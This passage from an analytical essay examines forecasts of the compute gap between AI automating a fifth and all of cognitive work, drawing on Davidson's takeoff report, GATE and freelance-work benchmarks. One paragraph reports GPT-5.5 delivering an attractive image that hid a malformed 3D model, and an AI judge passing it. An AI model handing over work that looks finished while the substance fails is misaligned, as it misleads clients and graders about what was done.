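The models improved, but some of the rise since October 2025 must be due to changes in how they were tested. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, a graphics chip when needed, and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. Even the higher limit is a quarter of the average project's price, so the work could still be profitable.

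An estimate of 12-fold growth a year in effective compute is based on training runs and training algorithms. It doesn't include better tools and workflows, which also count towards effective compute. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent therefore took more than 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the top row of the table is too low.

A project is also much bigger than one of Davidson's tasks, and many such tasks must go right for it to succeed. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 69 percent of the time completes 2.5 percent of projects, and one that gets each step right 92 percent of the time completes about 41 percent. The automation rate's rise of more than 16-fold would then reflect a rise of only a third in the success rate on individual steps. If the startpoint is measured by steps rather than whole projects, AI may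 have passed it before October 2025, and the steep rise since then belongs to the later part of the gap.

But someone paying for AI's work can't always use the individual steps it gets right. An advertisement with good animation but out-of-sync sound may cost more to repair than to commission again. The right measure of success therefore lies somewhere between single steps and whole projects.

The projects are also unusual in being well defined and fairly self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this point about the Remote Labor Index and similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. They expect AI to become more useful as it improves on these benchmarks, but say that even high scores wouldn't mean it could do all the work of digital professions. A freelancer gets a written brief and a folder of files, while an employee often has to work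 out what the brief should be and remember why the last attempt failed.

This affects both the level and the slope. If self-contained digital projects accounted for a fifth of what people earn (an invented figure), and AI could do 41 percent of them and nothing else, it could do only 8 percent of all cognitive tasks. And if management needed 4 orders of magnitude more training compute than animation, that difference would be part of the gap, but a test made up of freelance projects wouldn't measure it.

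METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is true of software. But on the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer, and if anything it rises slightly. Current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly. These results suggest that for work this varied, the kind of task matters more than its length. An estimate of the gap based only on task length would miss these differences, and so would a single automation rate.

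Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that was supposed to be behind the picture was malformed. Detecting this requires opening the 3D model in the right program and looking at it, which AI judges still do poorly.

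The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be good enough for deciding which model is better, but it would be much worse for estimating the compute gap. Between the earlier models and Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate rose by 5 points when humans judged the work and by about 16 when the AI did. A forecaster using the AI judge's figures would think progress was about three times as steep and estimate a gap about a third as wide.

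### Other measures of paid work

Brand and Burnham's review also covers GDPval and APEX-Agents, two other tests of digital work outside programming. OpenAI's GDPval relies on experts from each industry to judge AI's work. OpenAI also built an automated grader and found that it agreed with the experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. That is a much smaller problem than the one on the Remote Labor Index, but OpenAI still doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for people.

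Models score about twice as high on one test of professional work as on another. The newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, reports results on 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 percent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21 percent. The software around the models may explain some of the difference.

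The choice of scoring rule makes nearly as much difference. Snorkel AI lists both a pass rate and a score for each model, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score is 77.4 percent. If the score includes credit for partly finished work, as it appears to, the model did less than half of the work as measured by pass rate, but more than three-quarters as measured by score.

These tests cover only work where someone could write the task down, package the files and judge the result. Because they all omit other kinds of work, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looks.

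### The present share as an input

To locate the startpoint, a forecaster still needs to estimate the share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform today. The freelance results don't settle this, because the share could be well below 20 percent if AI is far worse at everything that can't be described in a brief, or well above it if AI can do most of the small tasks inside projects it fails to complete.

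The uncertainty matters a great deal if the forecaster fixes the endpoint independently. Suppose the endpoint is 3 orders of magnitude above today's best models, and that training requirements follow the bell curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The gap then depends on today's share as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do today | Startpoint relative to today's best models | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
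|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.2 above | 1.8 |
| 20 percent | 0 | 3.0 |
| 40 percent | 0.9 below | 3.9 |

A higher share today makes the gap wider, because the distance still to go is the same 3 orders of magnitude in every row. If AI can already do 40 percent of tasks, it passed the startpoint some time ago, and the increase in training compute since then is also part of the gap.

The slope method can be used without knowing what share of the whole economy's tasks AI can do today, because it only requires an estimate of how quickly that share rises with compute. But it assumes that AI will become able to do the rest of the economy's tasks at the same pace as it did freelance projects, and the last tasks AI will become able to do are the ones least like those projects.

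## How the estimates are combined and why the range stays wide

Davidson's estimate of 4 orders of magnitude is a compromise between comparisons of brains, which suggest a gap of 2 or 3, and comparisons of AI systems, which suggest about 5.

### The weighting table

The *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations and gives each a weight from 1 to 5. All the estimates are in orders of magnitude.

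| Consideration | Best guess | Also stated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the endpoint | none | a low endpoint caps the gap | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | none | tightens that cap | 3 |
| Horizon length | none | over 5 | 2, or more if the endpoint is high |
| Differences between kinds of task | 5 | over 3, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | 5 | over 4 | 3 |
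| Animal brains | 3 | 1 is plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | 2–3 | 0.5 is plausible | 3 |
| Barriers to automating part of a job | none | a smaller gap | 4 |

Davidson says that a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table was one of the things behind the 4. It is easy to get close to that number. Counting horizon length as 5 and human brains as 2.5, the five rows with numbers give

(2 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) ÷ 14 = 4.2

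The barriers to partial automation have a weight of 4 but no numerical estimate of the gap. If that estimate were 2, the average would be 3.7.

The weights make little difference. With equal weights, the same five rows average 4.1. Three of the estimates are 5 and the other two are 2.5 and 3, so no weighted average can be below 2.5 or above 5. Someone who thinks the gap is 1 or 7 has to dispute the estimates, not the weights.

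Four of the five estimates also depend on the same guess. Davidson started each of the four with a lower figure and raised it because paid work is so varied and AI is much better at some of it than at the rest. Without these increases, the figures would be about 3 for differences between kinds of task, 4 for progress within one kind, 1.5 for animals and 1 for human brains, and the weighted average would fall from 4.2 orders of magnitude to 2.9. If each increase were twice as large, the average would be 5.5.

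The range stays wide partly because the estimates could share an error. If five independent estimates were each typically off by 2 orders of magnitude, their average would typically be off by only 0.9. But a mistake about how varied paid work is would push four of these estimates in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel it out.

### Low and high endpoints

The 4 is Davidson's estimate before he accounts for how much compute the endpoint needs. His best guess falls to 2 or 3 if AI that can do everything needs only 1e30 FLOP, and rises to 5 or 6 if it needs 1e38 or more.

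If the endpoint is low, the gap can't be wide. Davidson wanted the startpoint to be above 1e27, which is only 3 orders of magnitude below an endpoint of 1e30. If the endpoint is very high, the hardest tasks must take an extraordinary amount of compute to learn. The obvious possible reasons are long horizons and large differences between kinds of task, and both would leave plenty of easier work that AI could learn with far less compute.

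Open Philanthropy's published summary uses three such pairs to forecast when AI could readily automate all cognitive work. The startpoints are calculated by subtraction.

| Endpoint (FLOP) | Gap | Startpoint (FLOP) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 1e30 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 1e32 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 1e33 | 2050 |

From the top row to the bottom one, the endpoint rises by 6 orders of magnitude, half from a wider gap and half from a higher startpoint. The 2025 "crunch time" update lowered the endpoint to about 2e32 but kept the gap at 4 orders of magnitude, although Davidson's own pairings of endpoint and gap would suggest about 3.

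Davidson didn't know the endpoint, so he and Epoch AI also ran 10,000 simulations, each with a different endpoint, gap and set of other assumptions. Some combinations contradicted what everyone could see. An endpoint of 1e30 with a gap of 7, for example, puts the startpoint at 1e23, so AI would already have been able to do a fifth of all tasks in 2022. Whenever a combination implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy, or more than 5 percent of research on chips and algorithms, the simulation kept the endpoint and drew everything else again. (It kept the endpoint because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its estimates for the fact that nobody seemed close to training such AI. Redrawing the endpoint would have counted that fact twice.)

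Only wide gaps cause this contradiction, so excluding the impossible combinations removes more wide gaps than narrow ones and lowers the median gap in the simulations from 4 to 3.3.

A simplified version gives nearly the same result. Suppose half of the gaps are spread evenly between 1 and 4 orders of magnitude and the other half between 4 and 8, so the median is 4. The endpoint is 1e36 in half of the simulations and 1e30 in the other half. With 1e36, every gap is possible. With 1e30, a gap above 5.5 would put the startpoint below 3e24, the size of the largest training run of 2022, so the simulation draws a new gap. The median of the remaining gaps, across both endpoints, is 3.4.

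### Averaging lower bounds

If three people measure a lake with poles 1, 2 and 5 metres long and none of the poles touches the bottom, the lake is more than 5 metres deep, even though the average pole length is 2.7 metres. The two shorter poles add no information beyond what the longest one provides.

The main objection in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* to how Davidson combined the evidence is that averaging the brain comparisons and the benchmarks makes no sense. The reviewer regards both as lower bounds on the gap, and so thinks a forecaster should, roughly speaking, use the largest.

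Before Davidson raised them, his figures were 1.5 for animals, 1 for human brains and 3 for the spacing between benchmarks. Their average is 1.8, but if all three are lower bounds, the gap must be at least the largest of them, 3. Without the questionable reduction for the Chinchilla study, it is at least 4.

Davidson answers much of this objection in the text. He says repeatedly that the brain figures are underestimates, and he raises them before averaging, so he isn't simply averaging lower bounds. The reviewer also complained that the draft's table treated a lower bound of 4 as a point estimate. The published table lists the lower bound for differences between tasks (over 3) separately from the best guess (5).

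But the estimates still conflict. If the benchmarks show that the gap is more than 3, Davidson's best guess from human brains, 2.5, must be too low, yet it still pulls the weighted average down. Raising both brain estimates to 4 brings the average to 4.6, and leaving them out brings it to 5. Counting the barriers to partial automation as a gap of 2 then lowers the 4.6 to 4.1. So Davidson's estimate of 4 could still be right, but because of these barriers rather than the brain estimates.

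The same problem affects an argument in Open Philanthropy's summary, which says that a gap much below 2 orders of magnitude fits poorly with how AI improves with compute, and that one much above 5 is in tension with how intelligence varies with brain size. The first claim is sound, but the second rests on a lower bound of 2, which is compatible with a gap of 8. The distance between the AI of the time and the endpoint does set an upper limit on the gap, but in 2022 that distance was more than 11 orders of magnitude.

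The reviewer's rule also has a weakness, because it tends to pick a bound that was overestimated. If five bounds were actually equal and each estimate had a standard error of 1 order of magnitude, the largest estimate would on average be about 1.2 orders of magnitude too high. The largest bound in Davidson's table comes from horizon length. He gave it a low weight, and AI's later progress on long tasks counts against it. It seems better to start from the largest reasonably trustworthy bound, the one from benchmarks, and go somewhat above it. That gives a best guess of about 5 orders of magnitude, before any reduction for barriers to partial automation.

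The reviewer thought Davidson's framework, if correct, probably underestimated the gap and so made takeoff look too fast. They still didn't expect a slow takeoff, because they saw a good chance that some new algorithmic trick would get AI to the endpoint much sooner than any such framework could predict.

### GATE's gap fraction

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance still to go:

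gap fraction = (log₁₀ C(100%) − log₁₀ C(20%)) ÷ (log₁₀ C(100%) − log₁₀ C(initial))

C(initial) is the largest training run at the start of 2025, which GATE puts at 5e25 FLOP. GATE's endpoint is 10^36.5 FLOP, or about 3e36, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude higher. GATE's text gives the gap as 0.52 of that distance, and its table of default settings gives 0.55, so the gap is 5.6 or 5.9 orders of magnitude.

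The fraction is based on several studies that suggested AI could automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade. On the trend of the time, training compute would grow by 5 orders of magnitude in a decade, which puts the startpoint at about 10^30.5. The endpoint is 6 orders of magnitude above that, and 6 ÷ 10.8 is about 0.55. The startpoint is therefore a forecast of when substantial automation will begin, converted into compute. If it began after four years instead of ten, the same reasoning would put the startpoint 3 orders of magnitude lower and the gap at about 9.

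GATE's range for the fraction is 0.4 to 0.8. For the low end, it assumes that 2 orders of magnitude could take AI from insignificance to automating half of the economy. Doubling that to cover the other half gives 4 out of about 11, which GATE rounds up to 0.4. For the high end, it assumes that the next 2 orders of magnitude automate nothing new and that all the automation happens over the remaining 9, which gives about 0.8. In orders of magnitude, the range is 4.3 to 8.6. GATE also advises users to stay inside it because extreme values can disrupt the calculation, so the limits aren't purely a judgement of plausibility.

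These figures aren't quite comparable with Davidson's. In GATE's simulation, the share of tasks AI can do stays at its initial level, 10 percent by default, until effective compute reaches the bottom of the gap, then rises in a straight line to 100 percent. The simulated gap therefore runs from 10 to 100 percent, even though the formula refers to 20 percent. Going from 20 to 100 percent takes eight-ninths of that gap, or 5.0 orders of magnitude, with a range of 3.8 to 7.7.

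GATE's initial 10 percent also measures something different from Davidson's starting point. GATE based it partly on automation of all kinds between 1987 and 2017, whereas Davidson thought the AI of 2022 could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. Starting at 10 percent makes 20 percent easier to reach. The two ends of GATE's distance also assume different methods, because the endpoint comes from Bio Anchors, which assumed 2020 methods, while the largest training run is measured in FLOP used with 2025 methods. If methods improved tenfold in between, the true distance is 9.8 orders of magnitude, and the gap before the conversion to a 20 percent start is 5.1 instead of 5.6.

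Using a fraction does have the advantage that the gap automatically depends on the endpoint. GATE's 0.52 gives a gap of 2.2 for an endpoint of 1e30 and 6.4 for 1e38. Davidson's conditional estimates were 2 to 3 and 5 to 6.

### The estimates on one scale

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose graph Davidson adapted, preferred a much lower endpoint of 3e29 and a gap of 2. Like Davidson, he reasoned that if AI able to do everything needs less compute, the gap is probably narrower too. When Davidson's model is run with these values and with algorithms that improve faster in response to research, AI does 32 percent of AI research tasks in 2026 and progress explodes in mid-2028.

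The table puts four central estimates of the compute gap on the same scale, from 20 to 100 percent of tasks. Its last column divides each gap by the distance from the largest or best model at the time to the endpoint.

| Estimate | Endpoint (FLOP) | Gap | Share of the distance to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3e29 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Davidson | 1e36 | 4 | 0.35 |
| "Crunch time" update | 2e32 | 4 | 0.75 |
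| *GATE*, converted | 3e36 | 5.0 | 0.46 |

Kokotajlo's estimate of the gap is a hundredth of Davidson's in compute, but the two estimates are almost the same as a share of the distance to AI that can do every task. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mostly about how hard it is to build that AI, and much less about how the easier tasks compare with the harder ones. Evidence about how hard it is to build would therefore do more to settle their dispute than another estimate of the gap.

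The clustering of these numbers between 2 and 5 is little reassurance, because the estimates are not independent. The "crunch time" update took its 4 from Davidson, Kokotajlo adjusted Davidson's settings, and GATE borrowed the concept from Davidson and cites his forecast as part of its evidence. Davidson's own numbers also vary a little. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a median of 3 to 4, while Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a distribution from 1 to 9 that is densest around 4.

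### Which uncertainty data could reduce

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. On the bell curve used earlier, counting 99.9 percent of tasks as "all" instead of 95 percent adds 2.2 orders of magnitude. Counting a task only where AI can do most of the job would cut the gap in Davidson's 100-task example from 4 orders of magnitude to 0.6. No experiment can settle which definitions to use. Forecasters could avoid the problem by publishing how much compute they think AI needs for 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent of tasks. Readers could then see whether two forecasters disagree about AI or only about what percentage counts as "all".

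Converting evidence into training compute adds a different kind of uncertainty, the kind that data could reduce most. The brain estimates depend on whether to square the difference in size, and estimates of recent progress depend on whether one uses pretraining loss or Epoch AI's index. The index conversion relies on only 12 LLaMA models. An expensive but straightforward experiment could give much better results. A developer would train a series of models that differ only in compute, give them all the same reasoning training, and test them on the same wide range of paid tasks.

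Tests like this would also replace some guesses. With a fair sample of tasks, weighted by what people earn from them, Davidson wouldn't have had to guess how much to add to the spacing between benchmarks. The sample would have to include work that researchers usually leave out because it is awkward to test, such as managing people or noticing that a machine sounds wrong. Other guesses can't be settled with data, such as what share of office work a chimpanzee could do if it were bred for employment.

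Extrapolation is harder to avoid, because the most important measurements come last. In 2022, Davidson had to estimate how much more training compute AI would need to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks when it could do less than 1 percent. Once AI can do half of all tasks, forecasters will be able to measure the gap from 20 to 50 percent, but on the bell curve that is only 1.3 orders of magnitude, and going from 50 to 99.9 percent takes another 4.6. If the measured gap turned out to be half as many orders of magnitude as expected, the rest should be about half as many too, provided the curve keeps its shape, which is least likely for the hardest tasks.

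### How the width affects the length of takeoff

In his slides, Davidson converts the range into years by pairing each gap with a speed. The last column here uses the middle speed for every gap.

| Scenario | Gap | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross | Years at 1.3 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 | 2.7 |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 | 6.2 |

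The slowest crossing takes 32 times as long as the fastest. Uncertainty about the size of the gap accounts for a factor of 8, and uncertainty about the speed of crossing it accounts for a factor of 4. So even if someone measured the gap exactly, the estimate in years could still be off by a factor of two in either direction.

Pairing narrow gaps with high speeds is reasonable. If AI that can do everything needs relatively little compute, the gap is probably narrow, and the largest training run will probably still be using a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches the startpoint. Developers could then cross much of the gap by putting more of the existing chips into one run, which is far quicker than building new ones.

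*Monte Carlo analysis* reports that, in the full simulations, AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from readily automating 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson's final range was wider, from 0.3 years to 20, with a median of 3. He gave more probability to very short takeoffs because AI might improve in a sudden jump and so cross even a fairly wide gap quickly, and to long ones because the model leaves out delays such as gathering data and getting new AI into use.

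### Why a narrower gap can delay full automation

A narrower gap makes takeoff faster, but in Davidson's model it also delays full automation. With the endpoint fixed, a narrower gap means a higher startpoint, so AI spends more years below the startpoint. During those years, AI does little to speed up research on chips and algorithms, and investors have less reason to invest in it.

To illustrate the size of the effect with round numbers, suppose the endpoint is 1e36 and the best models have an effective compute of 1e26. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI reaches the startpoint, and 2.5 times as fast after that. AI's own help speeds up the crossing by about that much in Davidson's simulations.

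| Gap | Years to reach the startpoint | Years to cross the gap | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.8 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

The widest gap gives the longest takeoff and the earliest full automation. This is why Open Philanthropy says in its summary that avoiding full automation before 2060 probably requires both a high endpoint and a narrow gap. A high endpoint with a wide gap wouldn't be enough, because much weaker AI could already be adding trillions of dollars to the economy or speeding up AI research.

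Part of this effect comes from how the model fills in the rest of the curve. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson interpolates the requirements between 20 and 100 percent of tasks. For shares below 20 percent, the model's code continues the pattern downwards, using the same two inputs. The table shows what happens if the hardest tasks become 1,000 times harder while the requirement for 20 percent stays the same.

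| Share of tasks | Endpoint 1e36, gap 4 (FLOP) | Endpoint 1e39, gap 7 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50 percent | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20 percent | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10 percent | 1.4e31 | 3e30 |
| 5 percent | 4e30 | 3e29 |

The easiest tasks now need about a twelfth as much compute, only because the hardest ones need more. This is an odd assumption, since discovering that AI needs far more compute to run a company shouldn't make anyone think it needs less to sort email. It also changes the timeline. In the model, investors recognize AI's potential once it can do 6 percent of tasks, and in this example that happens about two and a half years earlier. If the code instead holds the requirements for the easiest 20 percent of tasks fixed, that date doesn't change, and going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks takes 11 years instead of 8.6.

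Davidson's version has some merit. If tasks above the 20 percent mark are widely spread, those below it may well be too. But that is a claim about the economy that needs separate evidence.

The bigger limitation is that the result holds only if nothing else changes along with the gap. Whatever makes the gap wide may also make early AI less useful to researchers. Suppose the gap is wide because many of the harder tasks depend on scarce data or unwritten knowledge. Chip design and AI research probably include some of those tasks, and people would still have to do them, which would slow the rest of the work. In Davidson's model, full automation comes later, even with the endpoint unchanged, if the gap widens from 4 to 7, the remaining human research work becomes a tighter bottleneck, and AI can't use longer thinking to make up for less training.
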